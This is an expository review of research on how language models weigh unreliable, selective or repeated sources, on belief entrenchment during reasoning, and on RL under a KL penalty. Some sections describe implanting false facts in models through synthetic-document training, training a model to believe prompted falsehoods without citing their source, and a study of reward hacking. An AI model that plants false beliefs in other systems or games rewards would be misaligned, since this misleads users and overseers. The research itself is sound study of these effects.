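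State media make up a much larger share of the web in smaller languages. They supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages, and somewhat more than half of that, about a tenth of all the Uyghur text, comes from controlled outlets. These outlets don't necessarily share a point of view, since the classification Li and colleagues use counts both China's state news agency and the US agency behind Radio Free Asia as controlled.

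Some developers remove text they expect to be skewed. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filtered Russian-language pages by topic as well as by source. Russian law suppresses opposing views on certain subjects, so they expected pages on those subjects to give mostly the official view, even when the writers had no connection with state media. They relied on evidence from outside the corpus: the law itself and regulators' decisions about particular websites. Filtering keeps the model from favoring the official view just because few pages oppose it, but it can't supply the Russian pages that people were afraid to write.

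## Do language models discount unreliable and selective sources?

Developers can filter a corpus only if they already know which pages are likely to be skewed. They would need to know less if models themselves gave less weight to doubtful sources. Whether models do this is easiest to test in the prompt, where a researcher controls both the evidence and what the model is told about its source.

To discount an unreliable source correctly, a reader needs to know how often its statements are false. A selective source's statements may all be true, so the reader needs to know how it chooses what to report, as in the coin puzzle. Nearly all the experiments concern unreliable sources.

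### Evidence without a doubtful source

Models update fairly well when they see the evidence directly. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested models on sequences of flips from biased coins. The models often started from a poor prior, but their estimates then moved broadly as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the remaining error came from the prior rather than the updating.

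*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) found the same competence in written reasoning. When models received a new batch of results, they added the new counts to the old ones and calculated a single proportion in 94–99% of their chains of thought. For example, if 12 of 16 earlier trials succeeded and 1 of 4 new ones did, the pooled rate is 13 in 20. But when a prompt gives only the earlier success rate, such as 75%, the model has no earlier counts to add and has to judge how much weight to give the statement. The three models in this test used different rules to do this.

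Language models handle less tidy evidence less well. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models to infer a traveller's preferences from their flight choices over several rounds. The models' recommendations improved less with each round than they should have. Training the models to imitate a Bayesian program's predictions improved their recommendations, and the gain carried over to other tasks.

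In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) tested the arithmetic separately from the judgement of the source. They used ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, some differing only in the amount of reasoning. Their game adapts the psychologists' experiment with two bags of chips, replacing the bags with urns. The model is shown one chip from an unknown urn and given a participant's report of the colour of another. If 70% of the chips are red in one urn and 30% in the other, being shown a red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red urn by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. A report of "red" from someone who tells the truth 80% of the time multiplies them by only 0.62/0.38, or 1.63.

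Nine of the ten configurations combined the evidence correctly, given the reliability they had assigned to the reporter. The prompt did not say how reliable the reporter was, and the models' estimates varied widely. Some models noted that they had no track record for the reporter and treated the report as worthless. Claude Opus 5 also noted this about one reporter but assumed 90% reliability.

### Hints of known accuracy

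A model might do better if the prompt stated the source's reliability. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* with four-option questions. The prompt described a predictor that is correct with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, then named the predictor's choice.

If the named option is right, the predictor names it with probability *r*. If another option is right, the predictor names this one with probability (1−*r*)/3. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3*r*/(1−*r*), and the logarithm of the odds on the named option should change by

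ideal shift = log(3*r*/(1−*r*))

At 25% accuracy the predictor does no better than chance, so the ratio is 1 and the shift is zero. At 50% the ratio is 3 and the shift is 1.10, and at 90% the ratio is 27 and the shift is 3.30. A model that gave the option a 40% chance before the hint should therefore stay at 40% if the accuracy is 25%, rise to 67% if it is 50%, and rise to 95% if it is 90%. If the stated accuracy is below 25%, the hint is evidence against the option.

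Guo and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B, with hints at nine stated accuracies. Each model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and answered 200 questions 200 times at every stated accuracy. Only the stated accuracy changed, so the hints were equally good throughout.

| Stated accuracy | Ideal shift | Qwen's average shift | Gemma's average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
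| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 2.10 |

Qwen and Gemma both moved towards the option the predictor hinted at, at every level of predictor accuracy. Without a hint, each model chose that option 49% of the time. A hint from a predictor at chance level raised this to 85% for Qwen and 72% for Gemma. Qwen's shift would have been right for a predictor that was about 83% accurate, and Gemma's for one that was about 62% accurate. Even when the prompt said that the predictor was never correct, Qwen chose the hinted option 79% of the time and Gemma 73%.

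The predictor's stated accuracy had some effect on Qwen, whose shift at 95% was close to ideal. It had hardly any effect on Gemma, which followed bad predictors too much and excellent ones too little. As the stated accuracy goes from 5% to 95%, the ideal shift rises by 5.89, while Qwen's rose by 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40.

The models moved away from an option when the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was *not* that option. The average shifts were −3.1 for Qwen and −1.5 for Gemma. But the models did not infer that a very inaccurate predictor's choice is evidence against that choice.

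In another test, the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The average shift was still about +0.44 in both models, enough to raise an option from 50% to 61%. The description did reduce the hint's influence, since a hint from the user's dog produced a shift of at least 2. In its reasoning, the model sometimes rejected the suggestion because of the malicious intent and sometimes treated it as an instruction.

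Guo and colleagues suggest that training may produce this habit by rewarding models for agreeing with hints. They trained a very small model by rewarding it equally for following an informative source and a worthless one. It learned to follow both, although it followed the worthless source less strongly. This shows that such training can produce the effect, but not that it did so in Qwen or Gemma. The results for those two smaller models also don't show how the largest ones behave.

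### Recognizing the better source and using it

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models, including much larger ones, on 500 invented scenarios. In the basic conflict, two sources make incompatible reports. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked the model which source had the better record and, separately, which report it accepted. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else.

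If there are only two possible answers and the records are a fair guide, the odds are 7 to 1 in favour of the better source's answer. A model that always chose the more probable answer would switch answers whenever the two sources swapped records, which would be an effect of 100 percentage points. The table gives results for six models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of exchanging the records (percentage points) |
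|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

All six models could say which source had the better record, but only some used that knowledge. GPT-6 Sol's result is clear evidence that a language model can use a source's record to settle a conflict. But a user can't assume that another model will do so just because it describes the record correctly.

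The benchmark also tested whether models distinguish independent evidence from copies, which matters when errors agree with one another. Two messengers passed on either the same original record or separate ones. Giving the second messenger a separate record changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 percentage points, GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3, and Qwen3.5-27B's by 58.7. A second messenger with the same record changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 5.7 points.

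Models that used one clue well didn't always use the others well. Qwen3.5-27B distinguished copies from new evidence, but swapping the sources' track records changed its choices by only 0.7 points. Changing the order of the reports, which should not matter, changed them by 43.7 points. In a different arrangement of the evidence, GPT-6 Sol's sensitivity to whether sources were independent fell to 0.7 points. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the matter, nearly all the stronger models reached 97–100% accuracy, so the differences were in how the models handled unresolved conflicts.

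### Official sources, experts and repetition

Most documents don't include a record of their authors' past accuracy, so a reader has to rely on cues such as the type of source. A model probably learns how to respond to these cues from its training text.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or organization. They also invented the sources, so that the models couldn't rely on what they had learned about a particular newspaper in training. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. This preference is a reasonable default where official bodies are accurate, but where a government causes the skew, it would increase the government's influence on the answer.

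Repeating a table reversed the models' ranking of the sources. All 13 models favoured a social media user over a government agency when the prompt contained the user's table twice and the agency's once. On average, the repetition changed their preferences by about 30 percentage points, although it added no evidence. The change was similar, about 34 points, when the second copy was attributed to another user. When both users' names appeared above a single copy, the change was only about 6 points and the models still favoured the government. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed.

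This seems to conflict with the benchmark, where Qwen3.5-27B largely ignored copies. But the benchmark's scenarios traced each message to its original record, and Schuster and colleagues tested older models, reading each model's preference from its answer probabilities without letting it write any reasoning. Their result may describe a first reaction that some models can overcome when the prompt makes the origin of each report clear.

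Claims of expertise also have a large effect. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, added one line to questions in mathematics, law and medicine, saying that someone thought a particular answer was correct. They gave this person one of four levels of expertise, which in medicine ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. Across 11 models, endorsements generally had more influence when the claimed expertise was higher.

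An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly without help. Its accuracy rose to 92% when a physician endorsed the correct answer and fell to 19% when a physician endorsed a wrong one. A first-year student's endorsement of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points. The model was also more confident after a physician endorsed a wrong answer than it was without help.

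Some of this deference may be sensible. A model that is right about half the time should usually follow a physician who is right 80% of the time, and it will then be wrong whenever the physician is. Mammen and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong endorsements and gave no accuracy figures for the experts, so we can't tell from a fall in accuracy how much of the deference was excessive. The hint study is more informative here because it has an ideal answer to compare against. Mammen and colleagues also read the answers from the models' output probabilities, so even the models built for reasoning had no chance to reason in writing.

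### What instructions can change

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an instruction can stop models from favouring particular news outlets, using 12 models and coverage of 3,855 events. For each event, a model chose among articles from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names while keeping the articles the same noticeably changed the choices, so the names mattered apart from the content. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the names' influence, and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. The experiment measured which article a model selected, not whether its beliefs were accurate.

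Warnings about a source have mixed effects. Guo and colleagues put their hints inside a web excerpt and added a one-sentence warning that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on the answer in it. The warning reduced the average shift by 1.0 to 2.0, but a shift of about 1.0 to 2.1 remained.

In the urn game, a warning made one model discard reports more often instead of just giving them less weight. Arnold and colleagues varied only the description of the reporter, who was truthful 80% of the time. Without a warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at low reasoning effort, treated reports as worthless in 34% of sessions when the prompt described the reporter as Black and 13% when it described the reporter as white. After a warning that the reports were "not always accurate", these figures rose to 72% and 37%. When the model used a report, the warning lowered the reliability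 it assumed for the reporter only from 0.83 to 0.77. More reasoning didn't solve the problem, since the figures at high effort without a warning were 46% and 9%.

Specific rules for using the evidence were more effective. In the benchmark on conflicting sources, restating the relevant facts just before the decision raised the effect of swapping the track records from 1.0 to 25.6 percentage points in Qwen3.5-27B. Organizing the same facts by source made almost no further difference. Adding a general principle for weighing evidence, without revealing the answer, raised the effect to 64.4 points. The principle had a similar effect on another model of the same size, but the smaller Qwen3.5-9B did not use the records under any condition.

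A model can also learn how reliable a source is by checking its reports. Arnold and colleagues ran the urn game for twelve rounds, scored the model's estimate of the reporter's reliability, and revealed after each round whether the report was true. In four of the five configurations, the gap in trust between reporters described as Black and white fell below 0.02 by the last rounds. Scoring Luna without revealing the truth made it worse. It treated nearly every reporter as worthless from the first round and did not change its estimate. An instruction to be accurate could not replace the independent check that the revealed chips provided.

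### Evidence that is missing

A model can allow for an omission only if it notices or suspects that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave 14 models an original document and an edited copy and asked them what was missing from the copy. The task was difficult even for leading models of the time. A model reading a skewed corpus has a harder task because it has no original for comparison.

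*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that giving a model only part of the relevant evidence slightly raised its confidence. This may have been reasonable, since the partial evidence was accurate and useful. The study also found that the model's confidence did not properly reflect how unreliable the evidence was.

The closest test of reasoning from omissions comes from medicine. Doctors tend to order certain lab tests only when they suspect something is wrong, so a missing result can be a good sign. In *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) asked models to estimate the risk of death for 500 coronary care patients from their lab results. They scored the estimates by log-loss, the same measure of prediction error that pretraining minimizes. Lower scores are better, and a model that always estimated 50% would score 0.693.

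Marking the absent tests as "Not measured" made little difference on average. With those labels, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 0.534. When the researchers also asked it to work out what the missing tests might mean, its score worsened to 0.568. When they instead explained what a missing test might mean, for example that doctors may omit a test because a patient is stable, its score improved to 0.426. The 32-billion-parameter version followed the same pattern, with scores of 0.572, 0.644 and 0.489. The two smaller versions improved with both instructions, but more with the explanation.

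These models could use an explanation of what an omission meant, but the larger ones couldn't reliably produce one themselves. Even the successful instruction contained much of the conclusion, since it specified whether a missing test should raise or lower their estimates. The models did not have to use a rule about what gets reported to work out how far those estimates should move.

No published experiment seems to have tested that step directly, by telling a model the selection rule and checking whether it allows for the evidence left out. As a simple test, a researcher could use the coin puzzle, reporting the same four heads in ten flips under each of the three selection rules and comparing the model's answers with 0.94, 0.20 and 0.69. A strong current model might well solve this as an explicit probability problem, so the researcher would learn more by mentioning the rule in passing, in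 a set of news reports or medical studies, and asking only for a conclusion about the facts.

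## Does thinking longer remove a false belief or entrench it?

A model that reads a doubtful claim in its prompt can compare the claim with what it learned in pretraining. The comparison is harder when the falsehood came from a skewed corpus, because training stores it in the same weights as everything else the model knows. Researchers can reproduce this problem on a small scale by implanting a false belief in a model. They can then make the model think about the belief for longer and test whether the belief persists.

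### Implanting a belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that had already been post-trained. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each fact, they started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, with background, supporting arguments and consequences. A second language model then wrote varied documents set in that world, such as news stories, textbooks and academic papers. They trained Llama to predict 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens in all, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

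The false facts came in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some news reports |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
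| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The trained models repeated the false facts and also applied them to practical tasks. The model with the cake belief used 450°F when it wrote software for an oven, and the belief affected its estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Egregious false facts carried over to such tasks less reliably than the others.

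### Challenging the belief

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the beliefs in three ways. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the error in a passage that stated the false fact. They had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the belief over four turns and point out the contradictions it led to.

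Most of the beliefs survived, and the models often defended them with details from the invented world. The egregiously false ones broke down more easily. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it. The model seems to have kept both the true and false laws and used whichever one the question brought up.

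Slocum and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers that label a statement as true or false based on the model's internal representation of it. A probe trained on general knowledge mostly labeled the implanted falsehoods as true, except for the egregious ones, and labeled the facts they had replaced as false.

In a stricter test, they trained probes to catch implanted falsehoods in a smaller model. The probes missed every falsehood about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events, but caught the less plausible ones. But a probe can catch a falsehood even if the model doesn't disbelieve it. The invented documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected that instead.

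### More time to think

To test longer thinking, Slocum and colleagues implanted six falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before it answers. Two were egregious, two were subtle and two concerned events before the end of the training data. They lengthened the reasoning in four ways: asking for up to 30 steps, asking for increasingly rigorous analysis, telling the model to think for anything from five seconds to a working day, and forcing it to use an exact number of tokens. Each time, they also told it to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted its other knowledge.

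None of the four methods consistently weakened the beliefs. In one chain of thought about cakes, Qwen wrote that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. The model switched between the true and false versions partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious false facts and away from it on more plausible ones. The extra reasoning seems to have favoured whichever version was more plausible to the model.

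The longest chains of thought were about 1,200 tokens, or roughly 900 words, which is short by current standards. Slocum and colleagues stopped there because the model had begun to repeat itself. They suggest that reasoning training gives models little incentive to question what they firmly believe, and that later models may learn to do so. The experiment shows that extra length alone did not help this model, but not what a model trained to examine its own beliefs could do.

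### Falsehoods that clash and falsehoods that fit

The four grades differ in how much a falsehood conflicts with the model's other knowledge. An inverse cube law of gravity contradicts planetary orbits and every physics textbook in the corpus, whereas a false claim about a golfer's decision has few consequences to check. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to a false claim predicted fairly well how firmly the belief would hold once implanted.

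An isolated falsehood should therefore be easier to expose than a consistent misrepresentation of a whole subject. But Slocum and colleagues implanted individual facts rather than large systems of connected beliefs, so their study supports this conclusion only indirectly.

Conflicts also seem to do little to correct a false belief unless something prompts the model to look for them. Even for the egregious facts, longer thinking did not reliably weaken the belief, but asking the model to criticize a specific passage often exposed the error.

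An implanted belief could be easier or harder to correct than one learned from a skewed corpus. It could be easier because Llama had learned the true facts, or at least much that bore on them, before it saw the false documents, so it had more to correct itself with than a model whose corpus never contained the truth. It could be harder because the false documents came last, made up half the training texts at that stage and were almost never contradicted. In an ordinary corpus, a false claim makes up a tiny share of the text and often appears alongside denials. The failure to correct a plausible implanted belief is discouraging for a corpus that omits the truth, but a model might do better where the corpus contains both versions.

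Training on invented documents doesn't always have deep effects. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (getting high scores by exploiting flaws in a test) as compatible with good behaviour. This belief was meant to keep the model from misbehaving more generally when it learned to hack rewards, but the documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

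### False facts in the prompt

When a false claim appears in the prompt, the model can attribute it to the prompt. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B. The original model often went along with a fact but almost always mentioned where it had come from.

Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's intermediate states into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. Slocum and colleagues had found similar behaviour in models merely prompted to believe a fact, which used it in practical tasks but often gave it up when challenged. The internal evidence is less consistent, because the general-knowledge probe used by Slocum's team had classed most prompted falsehoods as true.

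Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model that would believe whatever fact they put in the prompt. They trained Qwen on invented documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact stated at the start of each document. They then tested it on facts not in the training. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of answers that met this standard rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The internal signs of disbelief also largely disappeared.

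The resulting beliefs were weaker under challenge than beliefs implanted one at a time. Beliefs about events after the end of the training data were also weak, though Slocum and colleagues had found these among the easiest to implant. With no other information about such an event, the model's answers tended to follow the prompt.

A model may learn a claim in training without learning the warning that came with it. In one version of their experiment, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying the document was synthetic and designed to make a language model believe something false. The notice weakened only the egregious beliefs. When asked directly, models could easily tell from the notice that the documents were untrustworthy, but they still absorbed the contents. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with more or less credible ones also made little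 difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models relied more on a source whose claims had matched the rest of their training data, but the effect was small.

### Predictable changes of mind

Longer reasoning could do active harm if it pushes a model further towards its first opinion. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested for this kind of belief entrenchment using a condition that any rational change of mind should meet. If someone who gives rain a 70% chance already expects to say 80% after more thought, she should say 80% now. Her next change of mind might go either way, but its expected size is zero. This is the martingale property:

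E[Δb | b_prior = p] = 0, for every p

Here b_prior is the reasoner's probability before thinking, and Δb is the change thinking produces. The informed listener in the coin puzzle satisfied this condition.

To measure departures from the property, He and colleagues fitted a straight line to many questions at once:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b_prior + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. It should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones. With a score of 0.10, a claim that starts at a probability of 0.8 gains 0.06 more in one step of reasoning than a claim that starts at 0.2.

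He and colleagues tested six models on forecasts of real events, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference should accept a research paper. They ran each task with no special instruction, with an instruction to be critical of the model's own opinion, and with an instruction to argue only for it. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 settings in which a model wrote a chain of thought. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the contested opinions.

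Telling models to think critically hardly changed the average score, which was 0.072 with the instruction and 0.075 without it. All three negative scores came from paper reviews in which models were told to argue only for the existing opinion. That instruction should have produced the most entrenchment, so the score may not measure entrenchment accurately in paper reviews.

### Entrenchment or caution?

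A model with a settled opinion might state it cautiously at first and more firmly as it goes on. Suppose its settled probability is *s*, but it begins by stating 0.5 + *k*(*s* − 0.5), where *k* is slightly less than one. If it later states *s* in full, the slope is

β₁ = 1/*k* − 1

With *k* at 0.9, a model with settled opinions of 0.9 and 0.1 first states them as 0.86 and 0.14. The slope is then 0.11, about the average for contested opinions, even though the model's opinions never changed. The published scores are for single steps of reasoning, so the caution would have to fade gradually to produce this slope, but it is natural to write an argument that way.

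The measurement method makes this more likely. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the chain of thought and gave its own probability after each step. If the reasoning argued for one side throughout and the judge adjusted its estimates too slowly, they would move predictably toward that side. Two human readers broadly agreed with the judge, but they followed the same procedure and could have adjusted too slowly for the same reason. Independent random error in the judge's first estimate can't explain the result, because it would lower the score.

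Forecast accuracy helps to decide between the two explanations. If the first statements were too cautious, becoming more confident should improve the forecasts. But He et al. found that settings with higher Martingale Scores had worse (higher) Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Settings with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than the 0.25 Brier score that comes from always saying 50%, and those around 0.04 did worse. Something else that differed between settings may have produced both the high Martingale Scores and the poor forecasts, although the link remained when they controlled for the model, the prompt and other factors.

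He and colleagues also report that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average. This doesn't clearly favour the caution explanation, because they measured closeness by the absolute distance between probability and outcome, and overconfidence can reduce that distance. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, raising a forecast from 0.7 to 0.8 reduces the average distance from 0.42 to 0.38 but worsens the average Brier score from 0.21 to 0.22.

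Caution could therefore produce much of the pattern, but it doesn't readily explain why larger scores went with worse forecasts. A direct test would compare the model's initial probabilities with what happened. If events it initially puts at 70% happen 74% of the time, its growing confidence is at least partly justified, but if they happen 70% of the time, the extra confidence is an error. This test would not work for the contested opinions, where the scores were highest, because they have no known answers.

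DeepSeek R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason, showed significantly less entrenchment than the other models. When two copies of a model debated opposite sides of a forecasting question, the entrenchment scores were no longer reliably different from zero. Debate helped less with paper reviews, where most scores remained significantly positive.

### Looking for evidence that could refute a guess

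A model that can test its beliefs against the world has a better chance of finding its mistakes, provided the tests can expose them. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was "increasing numbers". Someone who suspected "even numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and get a yes, because that triple fits both rules. Trying 3, 7, 20, which breaks the suspected rule, would also get a yes and so reveal the mistake. Only six people got the rule right on their first announcement.

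*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the task for language models. Each starting triple fitted at least four rules, and the model had 45 turns to guess the rule and test new triples. The paper measured confirmation bias as the ratio of tests that contradicted the model's current guess to tests that agreed with it. In all 11 configurations, more tests agreed with the guess than contradicted it.

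Turning on a model's thinking mode raised its success without reducing this bias. Qwen3-32B found 33% of the rules without thinking and 41% with it. But it ran one contradicting test for every two agreeing tests without thinking, and only about one for every seven with it. The extra reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by letting the model make better use of the answers.

Two instructions designed for people reduced the bias. The first was to pick a property of the model's last triple and try the opposite. The second was to find two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement, so that every answer would be informative about one of them. In the six configurations that used thinking, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. Without thinking, the results were mixed.

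Training could make the habit of trying opposites last. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tests it had produced when told to try opposites. The model then did better without the instruction, and the improvement carried over to a different game, in which the player has to find out which objects switch on a machine. It also got better at correcting its own mathematics, solving 60% of problems from AIME 2025, a difficult competition, within five retries, compared with 33% for the original model. The gains for a larger model were too small to be statistically reliable.

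A test that fits a guess can sometimes refute it. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the true rule is "numbers that go up by two", then 1, 5, 9 fits the guess but breaks the rule, so the answer is no. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha made this objection to Wason's interpretation in 1987. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that their hidden rules were generally broad, which makes tests that contradict the guess more useful.

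Unlike Slocum and colleagues' test of longer thinking, the task gave models answers that didn't depend on what they already believed. But a model still filters its own evidence if it mostly asks questions that its current belief would lead it to answer correctly. If it uses a search engine the same way, it could get a one-sided sample from an accurate source.

### Stereotypes and political slant

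Many studies of reasoning and bias concern stereotypes, only some of which are errors in the statistical sense.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave models word-pairing tasks, such as matching words about careers or families with a man's or a woman's name. A score of 1 means that every pairing followed the stereotype, and 0 means no overall tendency. Across fifteen stereotypes, reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 averaged 0.13, while GPT-4.1, a different model that answers directly, averaged 0.41. Reasoning barely changed the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

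Apsel and Jones then repeated the test with associations that nobody regards as prejudice. The word "cause" often appears near unpleasant words and "restore" near pleasant ones, although models rate both as about neutral when asked. Reasoning did not significantly change these associations in any of the models. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring out values that developers taught the models, rather than reduce the models' reliance on word statistics in general.

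Reasoning can also introduce a stereotype. *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used questions about passages that sometimes don't contain the answer. In one passage, a Muslim and a Mormon run from a place where a bomb is about to explode, and the model is asked who probably planted it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning first wrote that it had too little information. It then brought up an association between Muslims and terrorism and chose the Muslim.

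This model was right on 90% of the questions without enough information, compared with 82% for an ordinary version of the same size, and on 95% of the others, compared with 79%. Wu and colleagues conclude that its remaining errors were no less biased, but a higher bias score is better under their formula and worse in their discussion, so the accuracy figures are easier to interpret. They also gave ordinary models the reasoning from questions that DeepSeek's models had got wrong. Removing the stereotyped steps from that reasoning made the ordinary models' answers more accurate.

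In other results, the effect of reasoning depends on the model and the test. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) tested five models on four sets of questions about gender where the correct answer was always that there wasn't enough information. On one set, a chain of thought raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 43% to 76%. On another, it lowered the accuracy of QwQ, a model trained to reason, from 85% to 68%. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) finds that the length of the reasoning predicts bias poorly.

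There is less evidence on political slant. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) compares Qwen models with and without thinking on the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places answers on an economic and a social scale. The positions were more tightly clustered with thinking on in all 24 comparisons, although the study doesn't attribute this to the reasoning alone. The questionnaire has no correct position to measure error against, so tighter clustering doesn't mean the positions are more accurate.

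A model's answers can at least be checked against real people's opinions. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) used data from the United States, Europe and Switzerland to train models to reason about how particular people or groups would answer political questions. The models' answers came closer to those people's actual views, but some bias remained.

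## Does reinforcement learning correct a model when answers can be checked?

Unlike longer thinking, a reward during training changes a model's weights. If the reward is verifiable, it can also serve as an independent check on the corpus. (A reward that shares the corpus's errors is a different matter.)

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches models anything new, but most of the dispute is about skills, such as solving competition problems. Correcting a false belief is a different problem, because a model with a false belief keeps giving the same wrong answer, whereas a model that lacks a skill may give many different ones. Training could therefore teach a model a skill without correcting its false beliefs.

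### The best policy under a penalty

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, use a standard result about what the best possible outcome then looks like. (GRPO is the method described earlier, which compares each attempt with its group's average.)

Let q(y) be the probability that the base model gives to an output y, π(y) the probability after training, and R(y) the reward. Training tries to maximize

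average reward − β × D(π‖q)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the cost of moving away from the base model. Now define

π\*(y) = q(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives R(y) = β log[π\*(y)/q(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the quantity to be maximized into

β log Z − β × D(π‖π\*)

Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore the base model's distribution, with each probability multiplied by exp(R/β) and then rescaled.

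If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, this becomes

odds of a correct answer after training = odds before × exp(1/β)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with exp(1/β) in place of the likelihood ratio. When β is 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000.

| Chance of a correct answer in the base model | Chance under the best policy (β = 0.1) | Chance that eight attempts include a correct one |
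|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.96% | 57% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 7.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 0.08% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 0.0008% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows a second obstacle. Training can't reward an answer the model never produces. If the model makes eight attempts each time it visits the question, it would produce the one-in-a-million answer about once in 125,000 visits.

A language model rarely gives an output a probability of exactly zero, but the probability of a long output can be very close to zero. Ni and colleagues note that a solution's probability can shrink exponentially with its length. If a model gave each token of a 100-token solution a probability of one half, the probability of the whole solution would be less than 1 in 10³⁰.

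Under the formula, correcting a false belief is no harder than teaching a missing skill, if someone can check the answer. Suppose a corpus leads a model to name Sydney as Australia's capital 99% of the time and Canberra 1% of the time. Rewarding the answer Canberra would raise its probability to 99.6%, but the correction would come from the answer key. The formula doesn't show whether training on checked questions also removes false beliefs that nobody has checked, because it treats each question separately, while real training changes weights that all questions share.

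The formula also implies that the chance of a correct answer never falls for any question. If a model gets worse at something during training, the cause must be a difference between real training and this ideal.

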